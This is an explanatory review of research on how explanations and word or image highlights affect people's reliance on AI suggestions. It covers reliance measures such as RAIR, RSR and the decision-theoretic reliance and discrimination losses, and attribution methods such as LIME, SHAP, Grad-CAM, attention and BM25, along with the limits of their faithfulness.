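# How explanations and relevance highlights affect reliance on AI suggestions in writing and decision tasks

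## Trust, reliance and how each is measured

Explanations and relevance highlights appear next to an AI tool's suggestion and show why the system made it or what supports it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) built a simple interface of this kind. A participant reads a hotel review and must decide whether it is genuine or fake. The interface gives the AI's suggestion in a line of text, for instance that the review is fake. It also highlights the words in the review that influenced the model's prediction and shows the direction and strength of each word's effect. The participant then accepts or overrides the suggestion.

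Ideally, an explanation or highlight helps participants accept the AI's suggestion when it is right and override it when it is wrong. But it could also make every suggestion look better founded than it is, so that participants accept more suggestions, both right and wrong. Experimenters try to tell these outcomes apart, and how well they can do so depends a good deal on what they count.

The displays come in four kinds. Highlights on the input, as in the hotel review, mark the words that drove the model's output. Error-span highlights mark the words in an output, such as a machine translation or a piece of generated code, that are likely to be wrong or need editing. A written justification gives the reason in sentences. For example, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used ChatGPT to explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine or deceptive. A source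 passage is the text behind an answer, shown next to the answer so that the reader can compare the two.

### Attitude and behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. Most AI research uses John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust in automation, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals", in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) connect this definition to older work on trust between people, which held that someone who risks nothing can cooperate without trusting. They also distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and people often trust models that lack it.

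Reliance is what a person does with a suggestion, so an experimenter can observe it directly. Trust usually has to be measured with a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI". They also use the example of a bank adviser to show that trust and reliance can differ. A client may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation as mistaken. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues conclude in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

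*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a questionnaire about trust and intention to rely with how often they followed the AI's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice. They help predict what people do but are a poor substitute for observing it. Use of the explanations was more weakly correlated with the questionnaire scores (0.26), and people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the system. A team that judged its display by trust ratings alone might therefore penalise the feature that got people to look at the evidence.

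Another problem with a single trust scale is that distrust may be a separate dimension, as Visser and colleagues argue. A person could then expect good results from a system and still watch closely for errors. That person would score high on both trust and distrust, which a scale running from low trust to high trust cannot show. The idea fits the task of catching wrong suggestions fairly well, although according to the survey, researchers have seldom tested the two-dimensional view.

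In behavioural terms, overreliance means accepting a wrong suggestion and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts correct suggestions and rejects wrong ones because they can tell them apart. This excludes the common case of someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system, since they will rarely go wrong but have not judged any of the suggestions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe such users as merely complying with the system.

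### Asking for one answer or two

To see whether a suggestion changed someone's mind, an experimenter has to know what they thought before. In a two-step design, the participant therefore answers alone first, then sees the AI suggestion, with or without an explanation, and gives a final answer. The procedure comes from psychological research on human advisers, where the person who decides is called the "judge". In a one-step design, the participant sees the case and the suggestion together and answers once.

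A one-step experiment can measure final accuracy and the share of right and wrong suggestions that people agree with, but it cannot show whether a participant who agreed with a wrong suggestion was misled by it or would have made the same mistake alone. The two-step design can show this, which is largely why it is more common. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies that used two or more steps and 4 that used one, and some experiments used both.

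The two-step design provides extra information, but participants who have already worked through the case and committed to an answer may stick to it when they see the AI's suggestion. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept the number of switches low in their own experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions don't involve an independent first answer. They reanalysed an image-classification experiment that had tested designs with and without this first step, and found that participants in the two-step design followed the AI less often and were less accurate than those who saw the advice immediately. Results from two-step studies may therefore understate how readily people follow a tool that shows its suggestion from the start, as most writing assistants do.

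Some researchers keep the one-step screen, where participants see the AI's advice before answering, and estimate statistically what each person would have answered alone. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants instead answer first, see the AI's prediction and its confidence, answer again, learn whether they or the AI was right, and then rate their trust from 0 to 10. Repeating this over a series of problems measures both trust and reliance, so researchers can track how a bad experience with the advice affects the next decision.

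### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues used the two-step design to define two measures that many later experiments have adopted. Both exclude cases in which the person's first answer already matches the advice, because reliance can't be observed when there is nothing to choose between. The remaining disagreements fall into two groups, each with its own ratio.

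Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct:

**RAIR = cases in which the person switches to the correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice**

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong:

**RSR = cases in which the person keeps the correct answer ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice**

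RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A person who scores 1 on both accepts every correction the AI offers and none of its mistakes. In these terms, underreliance is 1 minus RAIR, and overreliance is 1 minus RSR.

An invented example shows why the pair of numbers is useful. Suppose someone judges whether 100 reviews are genuine or fake with help from an AI system. On their own, both would be right in 58 cases, only the AI in 22, only the person in 12, and neither in 8, so the AI would score 80 and the person 70. Without an explanation, the person adopts the AI's answer in 11 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own in 9 of the 12 where only the person is right. With an explanation, the figures are 16 of 22 and 4 of 12. The table also includes three fractions common in this literature, in the form used in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

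| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 78 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Switches to the AI's answer after disagreement | 14 of 34 (41%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |
| Correct final answers after disagreement | 20 of 34 (59%) | 20 of 34 (59%) |
| RAIR | 11 of 22 (0.50) | 16 of 22 (0.73) |
| RSR | 9 of 12 (0.75) | 4 of 12 (0.33) |

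With the explanation, the person accepted five more of the AI's good corrections but also five more of its mistakes, so accuracy is 78 both times. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would report that the explanation had no effect, although it changed the person's behaviour a great deal. The explanation would look like a success if judged by RAIR alone and harmful if judged by RSR alone.

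The person also became worse at telling good advice from bad with the explanation. Without it, they followed the AI in 50% of the disagreements where it was right and 25% of those where it was wrong. With it, the rates were nearly equal, at 73% and 67%. They followed the AI in 24 of the 34 disagreements, and it was right in 16 of those. If they had picked the 24 at random, it would have been right in between 15 and 16 on average.

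Neither condition produces complementary performance, which is a joint result better than the AI or the person could achieve alone. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the person must reject more wrong suggestions than correct ones for the pair to beat the AI. Here the person rejects 9 wrong and 11 correct suggestions without the explanation, and 4 wrong and 6 correct suggestions with it. Both times the pair ends 2 correct answers short of the AI's 80.

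Real experiments have produced the same pattern. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that included examples with other kinds. RAIR was 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points higher with examples than with feature-based explanations (99% interval), and RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 points lower with examples than with no explanation (95% interval). The intervals are wide and the two comparisons use different baselines, but as in the invented case, people accepted more good corrections and more bad ones.

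Word highlights did better in the hotel-review experiment, where they raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a drop that could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were not simply following the AI more often. That interpretation is reasonable but uncertain, because the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05) with 199 participants. The AI was a support vector machine, a small classifier that predates large language models. It was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews to make it wrong on half of them, so participants saw far more errors than users of such a system normally would.

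Trust scores in that experiment were nearly the same without highlights (4.45 out of 7) and with them (4.40), so a study that measured only trust would have found no effect of the display. Participants with higher trust had higher RAIR and lower RSR, which means trust was associated with following the AI whether or not it was right. Raising trust would probably have led participants to reject less good advice but accept more bad advice.

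### Three views of the same answers

Not all researchers measure reliance the way Schemmer and colleagues do. Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments from 2018 to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They kept 22 of 729 search results and sorted them by three views of what reliance is.

Ten studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the AI's advice and the person's final answer. People overrely if they end up with the AI's wrong answer and underrely if they end up disagreeing with its right one, whatever they thought at the start. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which dates from 2023 and includes RAIR and RSR. The remaining two take the dominance view of Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. In this view, a person who drops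 a wrong answer for the AI's correct one shows "beneficial over-reliance", because "over-reliance" means being swayed towards the AI and "beneficial" describes the result.

On the traditional view, the person overrelied in all 8 reviews that both they and the AI got wrong. The appropriateness view leaves these reviews out, because the AI only confirmed a mistake the person had already made. The dominance view counts them as "detrimental reliance". As Schemmer and colleagues point out, a physician who abandons a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice is in a different ethical position from one who would have missed it anyway.

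The choice of formula considerably changes the overreliance figure for the same person on the same set of reviews. In the invented example without an explanation, the AI is wrong 20 times and the person ends up with its wrong answer 11 times, so overreliance on the traditional view is 55%. Calculated as 1 minus RSR, it is 3 of 12, or 25%. The appendix of Raees and Papangelis gives a third formula, which divides the same 3 cases by all 34 initial disagreements, giving 9%. Two papers that report "overreliance of 25%" may therefore be describing different behaviour, and readers need to check the denominators before comparing them.

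The review finds little agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Accuracy is the most common metric (16 studies), followed by overreliance (13) and RAIR (10). Only 8 studies report underreliance separately, so less is known about people who accept too little AI advice than about those who accept too much. Researchers behind the dominance view are still developing new measures. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics of how far an AI system influences its users beyond their agreement with it.

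The 22 studies have other limits. Participants in 20 of them were novices, mostly crowd workers, and close to half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used simulated advice. The working models in the others were often small, such as a support vector machine, a regression or the language model BERT. These results provide a fair amount of evidence about how lay people handle a classifier's labels, but weaker evidence about how an editor or a radiologist works with a current language model.

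### Separating how much from how well

RAIR and RSR describe two kinds of disagreement but do not show which failure does more harm. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the usual definitions. People working with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests they should have followed the AI more, which is underreliance. Yet when researchers examine the errors, most come from accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance. The invented person with the explanation fits this pattern, scoring 78 against the AI's 80, with 8 errors from following bad advice and 6 from refusing good advice.

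They address this by separating how much people rely on the AI from which cases they rely on it for. The reliance level is the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. In the example, this is 14 of 34 (0.41) without the explanation and 24 of 34 (0.71) with it.

Guo and colleagues then derive four scores by comparing the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

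- The **baseline** is the better of always following the AI and always following the human. In the example that is 80.
- The **benchmark** is what the rational decision-maker achieves by choosing case by case. If the reviews held enough information to choose correctly every time, it would be 92, since neither answer is right in the other 8 cases.
- The **mis-reliant benchmark** is what the rational decision-maker achieves when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, while still choosing the best cases in which to do so.
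- The **behavioural score** is what the real person achieved, here 78.

Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, the points lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the mis-reliant benchmark minus the real score, the points lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, 12 points in the example, so that different experiments share a scale.

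Without the explanation, a rational decision-maker limited to 14 switches would use them all on cases where the AI is right and score 84. This makes reliance loss 8 points and discrimination loss 6. With the explanation and 24 switches, the rational decision-maker would make all 22 good corrections, have to accept 2 bad ones, and score 90. Reliance loss falls to 2 points and discrimination loss rises to 12. The total loss is 14 points both times because accuracy is the same. The explanation brought the amount of reliance close to the ideal level of 22 in 34 (0.65), but it doubled the loss from choosing the wrong cases.

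Reliance loss and discrimination loss call for different changes to the interface. Someone who follows the AI too seldom may only need to learn how accurate it is. Someone who follows it at about the right rate but in the wrong cases needs help with individual suggestions, and a general message about accuracy may do little for them. Bansal and colleagues blamed overreliance for the results of their study with law-school admission questions, but when Guo and colleagues reanalysed it, reliance loss was minor and discrimination loss was large. In an earlier hotel-review experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained little from the human answers, so no explanation could have been expected to produce complementary performance.

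One weakness of the framework is that its benchmark depends on how much a perfect reasoner could learn from each case, which researchers cannot observe with free text because no case occurs twice. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound by treating the observed outcome as if it could have been known in advance, and check their conclusions against a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. The figure of 92 above is such an upper bound. Another weakness is the assumption that an explanation gives the rational decision-maker no new information, because it only reworks the case and the AI's output. On that assumption, a highlight can only be useful by helping real people use information they already had.

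### Why agreement rates fall short

The simplest measure, and the easiest to collect from a live product, is the agreement rate, which is how often people follow the AI's suggestions. Schoeffer and colleagues show that it doesn't measure how well people judge those suggestions. In a two-option task with ten suggestions, seven of them right, a person who follows only the seven right ones scores 100%. A person who follows all three wrong ones and four of the right ones has the same 70% agreement rate but scores 40%, the lowest score possible at that rate.

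A low agreement rate can rule out a person outperforming the AI. If an AI is right 90% of the time, someone who follows fewer than 80% of its suggestions cannot be more accurate than it, however well they choose which to follow. Above 80%, the agreement rate is uninformative unless the correct answers are also known.

Two measures of reliance can give different results on whether the same person relies too much. Schoeffer and colleagues define overreliance as following more suggestions than the AI gets right. By that standard, the invented person without an explanation relies on the AI exactly the right amount, because 80 of their answers match the AI's and the AI is right 80 times. Under Guo and colleagues' measure, the same person underrelies, at 0.41 against an ideal of 0.65. The results differ because Schoeffer and colleagues count the 8 shared mistakes as following the AI, while Guo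 and colleagues leave them out.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how an explanation changes people's reliance on an AI. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical explanations that both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% when the AI is right 70% of the time. The first lowers agreement with the AI from 50% to 30%, and people reject every wrong suggestion. The second raises agreement to 90%, and the only suggestions people reject are correct. In a small sample, people can also outscore the AI by luck. If seven of ten suggestions are right, someone who follows seven at random has an 18% chance of doing so.

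*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, tested the effect of written explanations. Adding them raised the study's score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down by type of input. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of trials with explanations, compared with 40.0% without. The researchers warn against interpreting the higher score as a sign that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong.

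### Suggestions with no answer key

Every measure of appropriate reliance above requires a known right answer. A suggested sentence for an email or a new opening for an essay usually has no right answer, so RAIR and RSR are undefined in those cases. Schemmer and colleagues limit their measures to classification, though they expect them to be extended to numerical estimates. Raees and Papangelis identify generative AI as a gap in the research, since one output can be partly correct and more valuable to one user than to another.

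Accuracy is also hard to use as a measure for personal and moral advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead examines which AI advisers people choose when an adviser's decision, its reasoning, or both match their own. Such a study can show what draws people to a suggestion, but determining whether they were right to take it requires an outside standard, such as a reader's judgement of the finished text.

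With writing tools, researchers can still count how many suggestions people accept and measure how heavily they edit them. An acceptance count is an agreement rate, so it has the weakness described above, and there is no accuracy figure to compare it with. It can also miss help that doesn't lead to acceptance. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) makes this objection about clinical decision support, where studies tend to judge a system by trust, reliance, acceptance or performance on the task the AI was trained for, and overlook other kinds of value to clinicians. Similarly, a writer might reject a suggested sentence but see from it what was wrong with their own, and researchers would count only the rejection.

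## How relevance scores are computed

Every highlight is based on a score that some method gives to a word, an image region or a passage. The interface shows the score as a colour, usually a stronger one for a higher score, and often uses one colour for evidence in favour of a prediction and another for evidence against it. Two tools can colour the same word equally brightly for unrelated reasons, one because the word pushed the model towards its answer and the other because the word is probably a mistake.

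### Linear weights and LIME

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the features are words, the weights can serve directly as feature attributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a version that compares each word with its average, on the assumption that words occur independently of each other:

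**attribution of word j = weight of j × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)**

Here xⱼ is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose "luxury" has a weight of 0.3 towards "fake" and appears in 40% of hotel reviews. The word contributes 0.18 to the score of a review that contains it and −0.12 to the score of a review that doesn't. The −0.12 is part of the explanation, but a highlight can't show it because there is no word to colour.

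Most modern models are not linear. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a linear model to the behaviour of a more complicated one around a single input. It needs only the input and a way to query the model. For a text, it works as follows:

1. LIME makes many copies of the text and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of the class in question.
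3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It selects a small number of words and fits a linear model to the recorded probabilities, choosing the word weights that make the weighted squared error as small as possible.

LIME outputs a short list of words, each with a positive or negative weight. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

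If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the text, no linear model will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the user the result. They consider LIME fairly robust to the random sampling of the copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

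### Shapley values and "not bad"

LIME's results also depend on how steeply the weights fall with distance, which the user has to choose. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this choice. Each word receives its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the words to an empty text:

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. Here n is the total number of words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the model's score when it is given only those words. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second is the change in the score when word i is added to S.

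A hypothetical sentiment model gives a score of 0 to no words, −0.2 to "not", −0.6 to "bad" and +0.4 to "not bad". If "not" is added first, it contributes −0.2 and "bad" then contributes +0.6. If "bad" is added first, it contributes −0.6 and "not" then contributes +1.0. Averaged over the two orderings, "not" contributes +0.4 and "bad" contributes 0.

On their own, "not" scores −0.2 and "bad" scores −0.6, but the phrase "not bad" scores 0.4, which is 1.2 more than their sum. A display with one number per word cannot show this 1.2 separately, so the Shapley formula adds half of it to each word's score. This raises "not" to 0.4 and "bad" to exactly 0. An interface would therefore colour "not" as positive and leave "bad" blank, although the positive meaning comes from the combination.

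Other methods divide the same four scores differently. The LIME-style fit in the table uses weights of 1 for the full phrase, ½ for each single word and ¼ for the empty text.

| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the word alone | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Change in score when the word joins the other | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| LIME-style fit | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Shapley value | +0.4 | 0 |

Depending on the method, "bad" counts as negative, positive or irrelevant. None of these results is a miscalculation.

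Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by proving that they are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The LIME-style fit lacks the first property, since it predicts 0.27 for "not bad" instead of the model's output of 0.4. Their method, SHAP, approximates Shapley values because an exact calculation for a 20-word sentence would need over a million combinations of words. Most models also can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the model's output over values the feature might have taken.

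Some displays score combinations of words directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes highlights that link pairs of words or longer spans, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it. Explaining large language models also requires scoring combinations. In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) replaced each word of a prompt with an underscore and measured how much the answers changed. When they told GPT-3.5 Turbo to "Respond in the form of a long story", the whole instruction usually affected the length of the answer more than any single word of the instruction did.

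### Gradients and attention weights

A gradient measures how quickly a model's output changes as an input changes slightly. A program can calculate the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass through the network, whereas LIME needs many separate queries. However, the program must have access to the network's internals to do this.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients to produce heatmaps for image classifiers. It takes an image and a class, such as "cat". The last convolutional layer of the network contains feature maps, coarse grids that show where the network detected certain visual patterns. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the "cat" score with respect to each map and averages it over the grid to get the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The interface stretches the result over the image as a heatmap.

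In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 × 14 cells. A heatmap this coarse can show that the network responded to the cat, but not why it predicted "tiger cat" in particular. The last step also removes negative values, so the user can't see evidence against the class.

Attention weights are part of the model's own calculation. When a network with attention processes a word, it gives every position in the text a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to average the internal representations of those positions. A high weight means that a position supplied a large share of the average, but because all the weights are positive, they don't show whether a position is evidence for or against a prediction. In a phrase like "not bad", the representation at "bad" may also already contain information about "not".

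### Scores for the words a model writes

Error-span highlights mark parts of a model's output, whereas the methods above mark parts of its input. The score for these highlights that takes the least computation is token probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible token. An interface can highlight the output tokens that had a low probability.

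A low token probability often means only that the model had several good options. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a coding example in which the probabilities drew attention to a function's name, which could have been almost anything, while the bug was a 1 that should have been −1.

They therefore built a second score that predicts which tokens a person will edit. Nine programmers corrected code written by OpenAI's Codex model, with six working on each task. A token's score was the share of programmers who changed it, deleted it or commented it out, so a token that three of the six changed scored 0.5. These scores apply only to the code the programmers corrected. A general tool would need a model trained on records of many people's edits.

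In translation, the equivalent is word-level quality estimation. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to mark likely errors in the output of NLLB, an open translation model. One used XCOMET-XXL, a separate model trained on errors marked by people, to predict the location and severity of errors. Another ran the translation model ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and marked the words whose log-probability varied most between runs. This method can miss a word that is improbable in all ten runs, because its probability hardly varies. As a best case, the study also had three translators correct each text, and marked a span as a minor error if two of them changed it and as a major one if all three did.

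On the two datasets tested, the variation between runs matched human corrections better than the trained quality-estimation models did. Even the best result depends on what translators chose to edit, which can be a matter of taste.

### Scores for sources

Tools that show a source passage need a way to rank passages. BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, does this by word overlap. A passage earns points for each query word it contains:

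**points = rarity × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))**

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length divided by the average passage length, and k and b are constants, often set to 1.2 and 0.75. Rarity is ln(1 + (N − m + 0.5) ÷ (m + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages and m is the number that contain the word.

Suppose a user asks about "refund policy" and the tool searches 1,000 passages of equal length. "Refund" occurs in 10 of them and "policy" in 300. A passage that uses "refund" once scores 4.6, while one that uses "policy" three times scores 1.9. A promise to give customers their money back scores zero if it uses neither word. "We never refund" and "we always refund" get the same score.

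BM25 does not involve the model that wrote the answer, so a high rank is no evidence that the model used the passage. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) tests for influence by removing the selected source sentences and checking whether the model still produces the content. This test works only partly, because a language model can often write plausible text from memory without the sources. However, a reader checking a claim may only need a passage that supports it, whether or not the model used that passage.

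On screen, all these scores can look like the same yellow patch.

| Score | What a bright mark means |
|---|---|
| Linear weight | The model adds or subtracts a lot for this word in any text |
| LIME | Deleting this word tends to change the output for similar texts |
| Shapley value | Adding this word changes the output a lot, averaged over all combinations |
| Grad-CAM | This region contains patterns that raise the score of the chosen class |
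| Attention weight | The network drew heavily on this position in one of its averages |
| Token probability | The model gave this token a low probability |
| Edit prediction | People are likely to change this token |
| Quality estimation | This word is probably part of a translation error |
| BM25 | This passage shares words with the query, especially rare ones |

### Faithfulness and plausibility

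*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

A hypothetical system might highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. An explanation can therefore help people without being faithful, meaning without accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer, so an experiment on users can't establish faithfulness. People can't judge faithfulness by looking at the explanation either, because they would have to know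 already how the model reached its answer, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by erasing words. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when they remove the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is how closely the output matches the original when they keep only those words. In the "not bad" example, removing "not" moves the score from +0.4 to −0.6, so the Shapley highlight does well on comprehensiveness. It does badly on sufficiency because keeping only "not" gives a negative score, −0.2. Shapley values automatically pass another test, listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), of whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output.

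Erasing words also creates broken sentences of a kind that may never have appeared in the model's training data, so its output on them may show little about how it processed the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by defining scores as faithful only if they predict the effect of a change to the input and the model's training has prepared it for changes of that kind.

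Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because explanations always simplify the model. They propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or type of input.

### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention heatmaps are faithful, mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. They argued that if attention shows which words are responsible for a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

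Attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and often found some that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternatives "was". One exception was medical notes that the model classed as showing diabetes, probably because a few words decided the outcome.

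Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered a trained model's attention weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any model would learn to attend that way. They also argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original models' predictions using different attention weights. They succeeded, though the new weights differed less from the originals than those in Jain and Wallace's search. They then gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this network's F1, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.700 with the new weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words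 matter. On some tasks, attention was hardly needed. For example, F1 on a news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 when all words had equal weight.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist and that researchers should not treat a heatmap as the one true explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are an imperfect standard. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions using attention to get faithful word scores when other methods, such as gradients and LIME, were designed to produce them.

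### Limits on what attributions can show

Those other methods also have limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, and which treat each feature separately if the model does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

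Such scores provably can't reliably show how the output would respond to a change in a feature. For any score, there is a model whose output rises with the feature and another whose output falls, and both receive that score. This is possible because the score also depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the input. A user who knows nothing about the model except the score can't be sure of predicting the response better than by guessing.

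The theorem assumes a flexible model and features that can take many values, so it doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent. But "not bad" shows the same problem on a small scale. A second model that ignores "bad" and scores +0.4 whenever "not" is present would have the same Shapley values, 0.4 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Removing "bad" would leave the second model's score unchanged but lower the original model's score by 0.6.

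Real models may behave better than a worst-case proof implies, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. They recommend deciding what one wants to know about the model and then querying it repeatedly. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 queries detected over 90% of the cases in which the model was sensitive to them, with no false alarms.

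*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for pairs of features that carry overlapping information, with the proof checked in the programming language Lean. Two equally good models may rely on different features in a pair. Any ranking of the features must then change between the models, be wrong about one of them, or leave the pair unranked. A company that retrains its model could therefore see the highlights change while the predictions stay as good as before.

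### Attribution in large language models

A classifier produces one output to explain, but a large language model produces a series of tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses graphs to trace influence back to the prompt through the intermediate text instead of scoring the prompt directly. On two sets of questions, using the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the graphs outperformed direct scoring in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%.

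In some recent tests of faithfulness, researchers blank out parts of the input and use each word's score to set the probability of keeping it. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours methods with high scores overall. If the input has ten words, a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps six of them on average, compared with three for a method whose scores average 0.3. The first method may look more faithful merely because the model has more text to work with. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. After this correction, their own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness for Llama and Mistral models, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

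Relevance scores may capture the size of an effect better than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 features inside a language model and recorded the effects. In the linear version of the test, SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05, effectively zero, with its direction. These were internal features, so the result may not carry over to words in a prompt. If it does, a display that uses green for supporting words and red for opposing ones could identify some of the words that matter but give them the wrong colours.

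## How people read highlighted words and images

Even if the scores behind a highlight are perfectly faithful, readers still have to infer from its colour what influenced the model. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how accurately people do this. Fifty crowdworkers each read 150 short sentences from online reviews, which an AI model had supposedly classified as positive or negative. Each word was shaded red, with a stronger shade for a greater influence on the model. In each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one of the words had been to the model.

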